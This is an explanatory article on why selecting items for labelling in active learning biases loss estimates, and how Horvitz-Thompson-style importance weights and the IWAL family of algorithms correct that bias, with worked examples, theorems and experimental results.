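# Statistical bias in active learning estimates and its correction by importance weights

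## Why does choosing which items to label bias the average loss?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program helps to choose the data it learns from. In ordinary supervised learning, a model (a function that maps an input, such as a photograph, to an output, such as the name of a species) learns from labelled examples. A label is the correct output for an input, and a person, an experiment or a simulation has to supply it. Labels are usually scarce. In a nature reserve, for instance, automatic cameras and sound recorders collect files much faster than biologists can look through them. An active learner trains a first model on a few labels and uses it to score the unlabelled items by how much their labels would probably help. Experts label the items with the best scores, the model trains again on the larger set, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

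The savings can be large. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, reviewed 164 studies and report an average saving of 64% of the labelling effort across seven studies that included a comparison with random selection. (Part of such savings can come from how repetitive wildlife footage is. When thousands of frames are near-duplicates, a small random sample does well too.)

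Active learning chooses which items to label, so the labelled items are not a random sample of the data. The model's average error on them is therefore a biased estimate of its true error rate. Weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection removes the bias, but it has not always produced better models.

### Risk, and what makes a good estimate of it

A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. It might be 1 for a wrong species name and 0 for a right one, or the squared distance between a predicted and a measured temperature. Write $f_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$ and $\mathcal{L}(y, f_\theta(x))$ for its loss on an input $x$ with label $y$. The quantity people care about is the population risk, the expected loss of a fixed model on data from the distribution of interest:

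$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x,y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\mathcal{L}(y, f_\theta(x))\right].$$

We cannot compute $r$ exactly because that would require a label for every possible input. The usual substitute is the empirical risk $\hat{R}$, the unweighted average of the losses on $N$ items drawn at random from the population.

An estimator is a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from data. Its bias is the difference between its average guess, over all the samples one might have drawn, and the true value. Its variance measures how widely the guesses scatter around that average. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so either can make an estimate inaccurate. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the sample grows. An unbiased estimator need not be consistent. For example, someone who draws a thousand random items and reports only the loss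 on the first has an unbiased estimator of the population risk, but its variance stays the same however many items they draw. The empirical risk is both unbiased and consistent, provided that the items are independent random draws and the model's parameters do not depend on them.

Active learning breaks the first of those conditions in two settings. In the stream setting, items arrive one at a time and the learner immediately decides whether to request each label. In the pool setting, the learner starts with a fixed set of $N$ unlabelled items and picks $M$ of them, normally without repeats. Pools are more common in practice. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell found that nearly all active learning in biodiversity work uses them, because the recordings are already archived. The proposal is the probability distribution over which remaining item to label next. It can depend on the items already chosen,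 their labels and the current model, but not on labels that have yet to be supplied. Many popular rules take the item with the highest score, so their proposal puts all its probability on that item.

### The expectation of the naive estimate

With only $M$ labels in hand, the obvious thing to do is to average the losses on those $M$ items. Writing $i_m$ for the index of the item chosen at step $m$ and $\mathcal{L}_{i_m}$ for the loss on it, this naive estimate is

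$$\tilde{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}_{i_m}.$$

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, work out what it estimates. Let $\mu_m = \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{i_m}]$ be the expected loss of whichever item comes up at step $m$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R}] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m .$$

If every remaining item is equally likely to be chosen at each step, each $\mu_m$ equals $r$, and so does the average. Under any other proposal, the average need not equal $r$. Machnio et al. (2026) make the same point in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*: at each step the learner samples from its own distribution, which generally differs from the data distribution.

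A little algebra on the first draw shows where the gap comes from. For a given pool with average loss $\hat{R}$, let $q_n$ be the probability of drawing item $n$ first. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{i_1}] - \hat{R} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(q_n - \frac{1}{N}\right)\left(\mathcal{L}_n - \hat{R}\right).$$

Each item contributes the product of two deviations from the average, one in its chance of selection and one in its loss. The sum is positive if items with high losses tend to have high chances of selection, and negative if they tend to have low ones. Uneven selection does not bias the first draw if it is uncorrelated with the loss, but a rule for finding informative items will rarely meet that condition.

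### A pool of ten items

Take a pool of ten items and a fixed model. The model does well on eight easy items, with a loss of 0.1 on each, and badly on two hard ones, with a loss of 0.9 on each. The true mean is $(8 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.9)/10 = 0.26$. Now suppose the proposal favours the hard items, giving each of them a probability of 0.4 and each easy item 0.025. (The probabilities sum to one: $2 \times 0.4 + 8 \times 0.025 = 1$.) The expected loss of the first draw is

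$$\mu_1 = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74,$$

nearly three times the true mean.

The second draw depends on the first. If the first item was hard, which happens with probability 0.8, one hard item with weight 0.4 remains, along with eight easy ones with a combined weight of 0.2. Once these weights are rescaled to sum to one, the remaining hard item has probability $0.4/0.6$, or two thirds, and the expected loss of the second draw is about 0.633. If the first item was easy, the two hard items still have a combined weight of 0.8, the seven remaining easy ones have 0.175, and the expected loss is about 0.756. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives $\mu_2 \approx 0.8 \times 0.633 + 0.2 \times 0.756 \approx 0.658$. The expected value of the naive estimate from two labels is therefore $(0.74 + 0.658)/2 \approx 0.70$.

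With two labels the estimate can take only three values, and it helps to see how often each of them occurs.

| Items labelled | Naive estimate | Probability under this proposal | Probability under uniform selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard | 0.9 | 0.533 | 0.022 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0.431 | 0.356 |
| Two easy | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.622 |
| Average of the estimate | | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Uniform selection never produces 0.26 on any single run either, but its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the errors cancel on average. The estimates in the two columns vary by about the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.23 for the active proposal and 0.21 for uniform selection. The root mean squared error, which also includes bias, is 0.49 for the active proposal and still 0.21 for uniform selection, so the active proposal's larger error comes mostly from bias.

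Labelling more of the same pool shrinks the bias, because the hard items run out. With all ten items labelled, the naive estimate is exactly 0.26, but then there was no point in selecting. Enlarging the pool and the number of labels in proportion does not remove the bias. If a pool has a million items in the same mix, the proposal still prefers each hard item to each easy one by 16 to 1, and one fifth of the pool is labelled, the naive estimate has almost no scatter but settles near 0.66. The naive estimate is therefore inconsistent, since it does not converge to the true average of 0.26 as the pool and the number of labels grow together.

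### Why the estimate usually comes out too high

The example assumed that hard items were more likely to be chosen, and common selection rules have a similar effect. Uncertainty sampling, which McEwen, Zhang and Stowell describe as the default in applied studies, selects the items whose predicted class probabilities are closest to equal. These items lie near the boundary between two classes, where mistakes are frequent. McEwen and colleagues therefore call error rates estimated on such labels "systematically pessimistic", and add that detection thresholds fitted to the same labels do not carry over to the full data. They regard the distortion as the intended behaviour of the selection rule, so a more careful implementation would not remove it.

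Farquhar and colleagues measured the effect on fixed models. The simplest test used a fixed linear function, a pool of 101 points and a rule that favours points far from those already labelled. The rule doesn't use the loss, yet the naive estimate was still too high over 1,000 repeated runs, because a straight line tends to fit unusual points badly. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and drew further test images according to how much each label would probably reveal about the network's parameters. The naive estimate was again too high. They had deliberately used 100 times as many zeros as nines and given random labels to a tenth of the training images, which they note makes the bias more distorting. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the bias was small and the scatter large. The bias was upward in all three tests, but its size depended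 a good deal on the data.

### When it could come out too low

A proposal that favours easy items biases the average loss downward instead. If each easy item in the pool of ten has a probability of 0.12 and each hard one 0.02, the expected loss of the first draw falls to 0.132, about half the true mean.

Some selection rules could plausibly make the average loss too low. When labels are very few, a model's uncertainty scores are unreliable, so practitioners sometimes choose typical items from the densest regions of the data instead. If typical items are also the easy ones, the naive estimate will be lower than the model's true average loss. Annotators can unintentionally have the same effect. McEwen and colleagues mention projects in which experts skip recordings or images that are too ambiguous to label, and leaving out these hard items lowers the average.

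Blind spots are probably the more worrying source of bias, because a model can be confident and wrong. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) examines searches for rare kinds of document, where random sampling would find too few examples at a reasonable cost and the search has to start from a biased initial set. A classifier trained on only some kinds of target document may give the other kinds low scores. A rule that selects documents using those scores may then never choose the other kinds, so later classifiers have the same blind spot. If the classifier would fail on the missing documents, its average loss over the labelled ones is too low, and the practitioner cannot detect this from the labelled set. The practitioner also does not know which kinds are missing and cannot easily anticipate the direction of the initial bias.

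Nair and Foppa (2026), in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science*, warn of a comparable pattern in which models perform well on the configurations an active learner selected but fail on chemistries or structures it left unexplored. This is weaker evidence for a low loss estimate than it first appears, because the models were trained on the selected configurations, and a model usually does well on its own training data however that data was chosen.

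### Fixed models and trained models

The calculations so far assume a fixed model, whose parameters do not depend on the labels used to evaluate it. This applies when someone has finished training a model and wants to know how well it performs. The estimate of the average loss is then the goal itself, so any bias in it makes the answer wrong.

During training, a learner adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the average loss over the labelled items, so a biased average means minimising the wrong objective. Suppose the learner in the ten-item example has to choose between the model above and a second one with a loss of 0.3 on every item. The first is better, with an average loss of 0.26 against 0.30. But the naive estimate from two actively chosen labels averages about 0.70 for the first model and 0.30 for the second, so the learner will usually pick the second. More data may not fix this. Farquhar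 and colleagues point out that if the pool and the labelled set grow in proportion, minimising the naive estimate no longer leads to the parameters that minimise the population risk.

Still, the goal of training is a model that works on new data, and minimizing a biased estimate of the average loss can sometimes produce one. Farquhar (2022) argues in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* that evaluating a fixed model can only sensibly be understood as requiring the bias to be removed, whereas in training the estimate is a means to an end.

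Training introduces a separate bias. A model fits the examples it trained on better than new ones, so its loss on those examples understates its risk. This overfitting bias would exist even if the learner had picked every item uniformly at random. Active learning bias, which Farquhar and colleagues call "statistical bias", comes from the selection and exists for any fixed model, including one that has never seen the labelled items.

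The ten items can show both. Suppose the learner labels the two hard items and trains a very flexible model that memorises their labels but is otherwise unchanged. Its loss on the labelled items is now 0, which is too low because the model was trained on those labels. Its loss on fresh data with the same mix is still 0.26, because it does no better on new hard items. If the old proposal then chooses two items from a fresh pool of ten, the naive estimate again averages 0.70, which is too high because the proposal favours hard items.

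In real training runs the two errors occur together, because the labelled items are both actively chosen and used for fitting. To separate them, Farquhar and colleagues remove the active learning bias with weights, then define the overfitting bias as the population risk minus the weighted estimate on the training data. *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (2021) measures overfitting in the same way, by training on the actively chosen items and subtracting the weighted loss on them from the ordinary loss on a test set. If both biases are written as the population risk minus an estimate, active learning bias is usually negative and overfitting bias usually positive, so they may partly offset each other.

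### How often researchers dealt with it

According to Farquhar's thesis, David MacKay noted the sampling bias in 1992 and dismissed it on Bayesian grounds. He relied on the likelihood principle, which holds that, given a statistical model, the likelihood of the data contains all the evidence, regardless of how the data were collected. Farquhar replies that the principle remains controversial, and that applying it here assumes a well-specified model, one that can represent the true relation between inputs and labels. The principle also doesn't help someone who wants to know a given model's average loss. The naive estimate in the ten-item pool averages 0.70 whether or not one accepts the principle.

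Deep learning researchers mostly overlooked this bias. For their 2021 paper, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth looked at the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers that cited a 2017 study in which Gal, Riashat Islam and Zoubin Ghahramani applied active learning with deep neural networks to images. The citing papers included theoretical work as well as applications from agriculture to molecular science. Two of the 15 mentioned the bias and none corrected it. At least two used active learning to try to correct an unrepresentative dataset, which works only if the chosen items happen to resemble the population more than the original data did. Farquhar and his colleagues describe the survey as informal, and it covers only papers from 2018 and 2019 that cite one earlier study, so it reflects only common practice at that time.

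Reviews from 2026 suggest that applied fields have been slow to change. McEwen and colleagues write that biodiversity monitoring studies rarely acknowledge the conflict between selecting labels for training and reusing them for validation. Most of the studies they reviewed took validation data from existing benchmarks and almost never counted the cost of those labels. Nair and Foppa report that nobody has yet systematically explored weighted corrections in materials science.

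## How do importance weights correct the bias when items arrive one at a time?

Survey statisticians faced the same problem decades earlier. A statistics office that interviews large firms more often than small ones cannot just average the answers, because large firms would count for too much. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, weighted each sampled unit in inverse proportion to its inclusion probability, which is its chance of being sampled. A firm with a one-in-fifty chance of an interview counts fifty times, to make up for similar firms that the office left out. Hansen and Hurwitz had published an analogous result in 1943 for samples that can include the same unit twice. According to de Waal and Scholtus in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (2023), these results mattered because they showed that a sample with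 unequal probabilities can still give an unbiased estimate, as long as the statistician knows the probabilities and none is zero.

The pool of ten items shows the method at work on a single draw. The proposal gave each hard item a probability of 0.4 and each easy item 0.025, where uniform selection would have given 0.1 to each. The importance weight is the uniform probability divided by the actual one, so a hard item gets a weight of $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$ and an easy item gets $0.1/0.025 = 4$. The expected weighted loss of the first draw is

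$$0.8 \times (0.25 \times 0.9) + 0.2 \times (4 \times 0.1) = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26,$$

which is the true mean. The same thing happens for any losses and any proposal without zeros, because the selection probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_n \cdot \frac{1}{N q_n}\,\mathcal{L}_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_n .$$

A single weighted draw is still never exactly right. It is either 0.225 or 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.07. This is much less than the 0.32 of a single uniform draw, but only because this proposal happens to give high-loss items higher probabilities. The opposite proposal, which gives each easy item a probability of 0.12 and each hard one 0.02, results in a weight of 5 for a hard item. The weighted loss is then 4.5 in one draw out of 25 and about 0.08 in the others. Its average is again 0.26, but its standard deviation is 0.87. The weights remove the bias under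 either proposal, but the remaining scatter depends on which proposal is used.

Importance weights require every item to have a nonzero probability of being selected, because no weight can correct for items that never appear. This excludes the popular rules that always take the item with the highest score, so the learner must select items at least partly at random.

### The IWAL algorithm

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, applied this idea to streams. A stream is the simpler setting for it, because the learner makes a separate decision about each item. (In a pool sampled without replacement, every draw changes the probabilities of the items that remain.) Their method, IWAL, searches a hypothesis class $H$, the set of candidate models, and calls each candidate $h$ a hypothesis. At each time $t$ it does the following:

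1. It receives an unlabelled item $x_t$.
2. It sets a probability $p_t$, which can depend on $x_t$ and on everything that has happened so far, including the labels already bought.
3. It flips a coin that lands heads with probability $p_t$. On heads ($Q_t = 1$) it requests the label $y_t$ and stores the item, the label and the weight $1/p_t$. On tails ($Q_t = 0$) it stores nothing.
4. It picks the hypothesis with the lowest weighted loss over the stored items.

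Step 2 is a slot for any rule that produces probabilities, and most of the theory concerns how to fill it. Writing $\mathcal{L}_t(h)$ for the loss of hypothesis $h$ on item $t$, the weighted estimate of its population risk $r(h)$ after $T$ arrivals is

$$\hat{r}_T(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\mathcal{L}_t(h).$$

The sum includes only labelled items, since $Q_t$ is zero for the rest, but it is divided by the number of all items that arrived. The table shows 1,000 arrivals from a stream with the same mix as the pool of ten, for a learner that labels hard items with probability 0.8 and easy ones with probability 0.05. Every count is set to its expected value.

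| | Hard items | Easy items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Labels requested | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Loss on each item | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Sum of losses, unweighted | 144 | 4 | 148 |
| Weight | 1.25 | 20 | |
| Sum of losses, weighted | 180 | 80 | 260 |

The naive estimate is $148/200 = 0.74$, the same as for the first draw from the pool, where a hard item was also 16 times as likely to be chosen as an easy one. The weighted estimate is $260/1000 = 0.26$.

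### Why the estimate stays unbiased when the learner adapts

The proof takes two lines. Fix a hypothesis $h$ and consider the moment just before the coin flip at time $t$, when $p_t$ already has a definite value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\mathcal{L}_t(h)\,\Big|\,\text{past}, x_t, y_t\right] = \frac{p_t}{p_t}\,\mathcal{L}_t(h) = \mathcal{L}_t(h),$$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_t(h)\,\big|\,\text{past}\right] = r(h).$$

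The second line holds because each arrival is a fresh random draw from the population, whatever the learner did before. Every term of the sum therefore has expectation $r(h)$, and so does their average.

The proof requires the coin flip to be independent of the hidden label $y_t$, given the past and $x_t$. A learner that follows the algorithm meets this condition because it has not seen $y_t$ when it sets $p_t$. Annotators can still violate it by skipping recordings that are too ambiguous to label. The true chance of getting a label for those items is then lower than $p_t$, so the weight $1/p_t$ is too small.

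Nothing in the proof needs the terms to be independent, and they aren't, since a surprising label today can change tomorrow's probabilities. Consider the running total of the errors,

$$Z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\frac{Q_i}{p_i}\,\mathcal{L}_i(h) - r(h)\right).$$

Given everything up to time $t-1$, the expected change in $Z$ at time $t$ is zero, which makes $Z$ a martingale. A standard example of a martingale is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The gambler can change the stake after each round, using any system, and the expected winnings remain zero, but larger stakes make the fortune vary more. In IWAL, the weight $1/p_t$ acts as the stake. The learner can adapt its probabilities freely without introducing bias, but small probabilities produce large weights, which make the estimate vary more.

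### The minimum probability

An unbiased estimate for one fixed hypothesis is not enough for learning. The learner picks whichever hypothesis has the lowest weighted loss, and so tends to pick one whose estimate is too low by luck. That is the overfitting bias, and weights do not remove it. Theorem 1 of Beygelzimer and colleagues controls it by bounding the error for all hypotheses at once. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, that $H$ is finite, and that $p_t$ never falls below some $p_{\min} > 0$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

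$$\left|\hat{r}_T(h) - r(h)\right| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}.$$

The factor $1/p_{\min}$ is the largest possible step of the martingale. By Azuma's inequality, a martingale with steps of at most $c$ rarely ends up more than a few times $c\sqrt{T}$ from its start after $T$ steps. Dividing by $T$ gives the $\sqrt{T}$ in the denominator. The term $\ln|H|$ appears because the bound covers every hypothesis at once, and $\ln(2/\delta)$ grows with the confidence required.

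With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 arrivals and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.05 for a learner that labels everything. It rises to 0.09 if $p_{\min}$ is 0.5 and to 0.46 if $p_{\min}$ is 0.1, which is nearly useless for losses between 0 and 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 with $p_{\min} = 0.1$ would take a hundred times as many arrivals. But for any fixed $p_{\min}$, the bound shrinks to zero as arrivals increase, so IWAL is consistent, meaning it converges to the best hypothesis in the class.

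Some earlier active learners lack this guarantee. A learner that only labels items near its current boundary can keep a blind spot for clusters further out and never find the better boundary. IWAL with a minimum probability keeps sampling everywhere. (The guarantee holds even when no hypothesis in the class fits the data perfectly, a case that gets its own discussion later.)

### Setting the probability by the range of losses

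A fixed minimum probability of requesting a label limits the variance, but it makes the learner request labels that give it no useful information. The rule that Beygelzimer and colleagues call loss weighting avoids this by basing the probability on the hypotheses that the learner has not yet ruled out.

The learner starts with all of $H$. After each step it discards every hypothesis whose weighted loss exceeds the lowest one by more than a slack

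$$\Delta_t = \sqrt{\frac{8}{t}\ln\frac{2t(t+1)|H|^2}{\delta}},$$

which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Call the survivors $H_t$. When $x_t$ arrives, the learner computes how far apart the survivors' losses on it could be, for the label that separates them most:

$$p_t = \max_{f,g \in H_t}\,\max_{y}\,\left[\mathcal{L}(y, f(x_t)) - \mathcal{L}(y, g(x_t))\right].$$

If, for each possible label, all survivors would incur the same loss, the label could not help to choose between them, so $p_t$ is 0. If some label would make one survivor entirely right and another entirely wrong, $p_t$ is 1.

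The rule also limits the effect of large weights. If the survivors' losses on an item can differ by at most 0.02, the learner labels the item with probability 0.02 and, when it does, gives it a weight of 50. Losses of 0.30 and 0.32 become 15 and 16, which would badly distort an estimate of either hypothesis's risk, but the difference between them is only 1. In general, $p_t$ is at least as large as the difference between any two survivors' losses, so dividing that difference by $p_t$ never gives more than 1. Subtracting the true difference in risk, also at most 1, leaves martingale steps of at most 2, however small $p_t$ gets. Azuma's inequality therefore applies to comparisons between survivors without requiring a lower bound on $p_t$.

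This is enough for learning, because choosing a hypothesis only requires comparing hypotheses. By Theorem 2, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and at every time $T$, the best hypothesis in the class remains, and the risks of any two remaining hypotheses differ by at most $2\Delta_{T-1}$. This margin matches, up to constants, the guarantee available to a learner with all $T$ labels, but it is loose in absolute terms. For 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.34 after 10,000 arrivals and 0.04 after a million.

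Under this rule, the learner records no loss where $p_t$ is zero, even if every surviving model would have got the item wrong. Omitting these shared errors doesn't affect comparisons between the surviving models, but it makes $\hat{r}_T(h)$ too low on average. The extreme case is 0–1 loss, which counts a mistake as 1 and a correct answer as 0. There $p_t$ can only be 0 or 1, so the learner labels exactly the items on which the surviving models disagree, and every weight is 1. Estimating how often the final model errs, and not just finding which model errs least, requires probabilities above zero everywhere.

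### How many labels the rule needs

Theorem 7 bounds the expected number of labels that the loss-weighting rule requests among the first $T$ arrivals. Up to the same failure probability $\delta$, it is at most

$$4DK\left(r^{*}T + O\!\left(\sqrt{T\ln(|H|T/\delta)}\right)\right).$$

Here $r^{*}$ is the lowest risk of any hypothesis in the class. The term $r^{*}T$ arises because two hypotheses that each have some loss can disagree on a similar share of the items, and removing other hypotheses does not settle those disagreements. The square-root term accounts for the labels needed to narrow down the class. If $r^{*}$ is zero, the label count grows roughly as the square root of the number ordinary supervised learning would use.

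The disagreement coefficient $D$, a generalisation of a quantity that Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007, describes how widely the good hypotheses' differences from the best one are spread over the input space. A hypothesis counts as good if its losses differ from those of the best one by at most $\rho$ on average. $D$ is small if the good hypotheses all differ from the best one in the same small region, and large if they differ from it in separate regions that together cover almost the whole input space. For linear classifiers of limited size, on data spread evenly over a sphere and with a loss whose slope has upper and lower limits, $D$ grows no faster than the square root of the number of dimensions.

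The slope asymmetry $K$ measures how much the difference in loss between two predictions can depend on the label. It is 1 for 0–1 loss and infinite for the hinge loss used in support vector machines. For logistic loss with scores between $-B$ and $B$, it is at most $1+e^{B}$, which is about 21 when $B = 3$.

These constants matter because a bound above $T$ is uninformative. Even with $D = K = 1$, the first term alone reaches $T$ when $r^{*}$ is 0.25. With $K = 21$, it does so when $r^{*}$ is about 0.012. The theorem therefore guarantees savings only when some hypothesis fits the data very well. Savings can still occur without that guarantee. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a population in which all but a fraction $\beta$ of the items sit at a point where every linear predictor gives the same output. Loss weighting never queries a label there, so it needs only a fraction $\beta$ of the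 usual labels, even though the loss they use, squared error, has infinite slope asymmetry.

Could a cleverer learner get rid of the term $r^{*}T$? Theorem 9 shows that it could not in general. The theorem concerns 0–1 loss and a class of VC dimension $d$, meaning that $d$ is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the learner wants an error rate within $\epsilon$ of the best, with $2\epsilon \le r^{*} \le 1/4$, there is a population on which any active learner needs a number of labels of order

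$$\frac{d\,(r^{*})^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

to succeed even half the time.

The population in the proof has one very common item with an obvious label and $d-1$ rare items whose labels are almost coin tosses, each tilted slightly one way. The learner must find the direction of most of these tilts. Each tilt is roughly $\epsilon/r^{*}$ in size, and detecting it takes about $(r^{*}/\epsilon)^2$ labels per item. A passive learner needs $d\,r^{*}/\epsilon^2$ labels on the same population, because it uses most of them on the common item. If we ignore constants, with $d = 10$, a best error rate of 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the passive learner needs 10,000 labels and the active learner needs at least 1,000.

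Inverting the formula shows the connection with Theorem 7. A supervised learner with $T$ labels gets within about $\sqrt{d\,r^{*}/T}$ of the best error rate, and an active learner needs about $r^{*}T$ labels to match it. On populations like this one, label noise limits the savings of every active learner, with or without weights.

### The experiments

Beygelzimer and colleagues first tried loss weighting with linear classifiers and logistic loss on handwritten digits from MNIST. They used 1,000 threes and 1,000 fives for training and the same number for testing, and compressed each image to 25 numbers. To make the computation manageable, they enforced only the most recent of the pruning conditions. They tried both the slack that the theory prescribes and a smaller one. With either slack, the active learner had nearly the same test error and test loss as a supervised learner with all the labels,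 and it requested fewer than a third of them.

A second version works with almost any kind of model. It trains ten decision trees on random resamples of the first tenth of the data and uses them in place of the surviving hypotheses. The probability for a new item is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the range of the trees' losses, so it never falls below 0.1. Finally, the method removes the weights by keeping each labelled item with a probability that reflects its weight, then trains an ordinary decision tree on the items it kept. On the same digits, this version matched the supervised learner with 65.6% of the labels. The next table shows the results for five other datasets. Its last column converts each gap in error rate into a number of test items.

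| Dataset | IWAL error | Error with all labels | Share of labels requested | Extra test mistakes by IWAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14.1% | 14.5% | 40% | 8 fewer of 2,000 |
| letter | 13.8% | 13.0% | 75.0% | 48 more of 6,000 |
| pima | 23.3% | 26.4% | 67.6% | 7 fewer of 230 |
| spambase | 9.0% | 8.9% | 44.2% | 1 more of 1,380 |
| yeast | 28.8% | 28.6% | 82.2% | 1 more of 500 |

IWAL's error was higher on three of the five datasets. On spambase and yeast, the difference is a single test item. On letter it is 48 items, which fits poorly with Beygelzimer and colleagues' conclusion that IWAL saved labels in every experiment without sacrificing performance. The difference on letter could be due to chance, but this is hard to judge because the published figures have no error bars. The large gain on pima is a difference of seven test items, so it isn't strong evidence either.

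A bigger limitation is the baseline. The supervised learner had a label for every item, so the comparison shows that IWAL lost little by skipping some labels, but not that it chose well which ones to request. A random three quarters of the letter labels might have done about as well as the three quarters IWAL picked.

### Active learning without a list of survivors

Loss weighting has to keep track of the surviving hypotheses, which is hard even for linear classifiers and looks infeasible for decision trees or neural networks. One bad approximation can also permanently exclude the best hypothesis. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) presents an algorithm that doesn't need to track the surviving hypotheses. "Agnostic" means it doesn't assume any hypothesis in the class is perfect. The algorithm keeps IWAL's coin flips and weights but changes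 the rule for setting the coin's probability.

When item $k$ arrives, the learner finds the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error so far. It then finds the best alternative among those that give item $k$ the opposite label. The gap $G_k$ between their weighted errors measures how strongly the existing data favour one label. If the gap is small enough to be noise, the learner always requests the label. Otherwise the probability is roughly

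$$P_k \approx \frac{C_0\log k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{1+G_k}{G_k^2},$$

capped at 1. Raising the constant $C_0$ makes the learner request more labels. With the constants from their experiments, an item with a gap of 0.1 is certain to get a label after 1,000 arrivals. After 10,000 arrivals its chance is still about 0.88, and after 100,000 it is about 0.11. The learner thus behaves like a passive one at first and becomes selective later.

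The new rule's query probability is never zero, so the weighted error is an unbiased estimate for every hypothesis, including ones from a different class. Loss weighting does not guarantee this. However, the new rule covers only 0–1 loss, while loss weighting also covers losses such as the logistic.

A sharper analysis replaces the minimum-probability bound. Each weighted term can reach $1/P_k$ but rarely does, and its variance is also at most $1/P_k$. For long streams, the error bound therefore grows with $1/\sqrt{P}$ instead of $1/P$, where $P$ is the smallest probability that matters. When $P$ is 0.1, this factor is about 3 instead of 10. With this analysis, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues prove that the final hypothesis has roughly the same error guarantee as a passive learner with a label for every arrival. Their bound on the number of labels again has a term proportional to the best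 error rate times the number of arrivals. The label count grows more slowly than the stream if we also assume that any hypothesis with nearly the lowest error makes nearly the same predictions as the best one.

They tested the algorithm with a standard decision-tree program, and this time they also plotted test error against the number of labels requested. To find the alternative hypothesis, they just relabeled the leaf that contained the new item. The active learner did much better than the passive one on KDDCUP99, a dataset with little noise, moderately better on all ten MNIST digits, and barely better on threes against fives. This pattern agrees with the theory, in which noise limits how many labels active learning can save. The small gain on threes against fives is also a reason for caution about the earlier result on those digits, which came from a different rule and a different kind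 of model.

### Later methods for streams

Chu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2011) modified the scheme in *Unbiased online active learning in data streams*. They chose the selection probabilities to minimise the variance of the sampling process, and fitted linear classifiers by weighted maximum likelihood. They compared unbiased active learning, biased variants and random sampling on 30 consecutive days of user comments from a commercial news site, and found active learning most useful when the relation between comments and labels drifted over time.

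*Active Learning with Logged Data* (2018) considers a learner that starts with labels from an earlier selection policy and then requests more. The combined method was the best or close to the best across a variety of datasets and earlier policies. In *Active Learning with Disagreement Graphs* (2019), Cortes, De Salvo and colleagues modify how IWAL narrows its set of remaining hypotheses. Their variant, IWAL-D, uses the disagreements among hypotheses to discard more of them at each step, and they prove that it improves the final model and reduces the number of labels needed. A further variant, IZOOM, changes the hypothesis class during learning, focusing on the region that remains so that the best available hypothesis improves.

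### Reusing the labels for another model

Other models may be able to reuse an IWAL sample, because it gives unbiased estimates even for hypotheses outside the learner's own class. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues present this as an advantage over selecting from a list of surviving hypotheses. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) tested how reusable these samples are. They picked items with a linear classifier in Vowpal Wabbit, a program for fast online learning whose selection rule resembles the one from 2010. They then trained other kinds of classifier on the weighted items and compared them with the same classifiers trained on random samples.

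The simplest counterexample has one input dimension and four clusters with alternating labels. The two in the middle are large, and the two at the edges hold 1% of the items each. A linear classifier must misclassify the edge clusters, so the selection concentrates on the boundary in the middle. A more flexible classifier could get all four clusters right, but this selection gives it few examples from the edges, and at small sample sizes it did worse than when trained on randomly selected items. Importance weights correct how much those few examples count but cannot supply the detail that more examples would have given.

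Large weights themselves caused problems in a second artificial dataset, where a sparse ring of items with the opposite label surrounded two dense clusters. A classifier with a curved boundary, trained on the weighted selection, had an error of 3.7% after 1,000 arrivals, against 2.3% with random samples. After 10,000 arrivals, the errors were 2.1% and 1.6%. In many runs, a single heavily weighted item from the ring had distorted the boundary. Van Tulder and Loog stress that this problem was hard to produce, because the ring needed just the right density and linear classifiers were not affected.

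The results were mixed on four existing datasets, with six kinds of classifier and 100 random splits. For mushroom classification, IWAL came close to random sampling, while uncertainty sampling did much worse, probably because it had ignored whole regions of the data. For Arabic handwriting, one of the flexible classifiers did better with IWAL's selection than with random samples. Training on IWAL's selection with every weight set to 1 improved the results in quite a few cases, most often on a simulated lung-cancer dataset and for classifiers based on discriminant analysis, but made them worse on the handwriting data.

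## How is the estimate corrected for a fixed pool?

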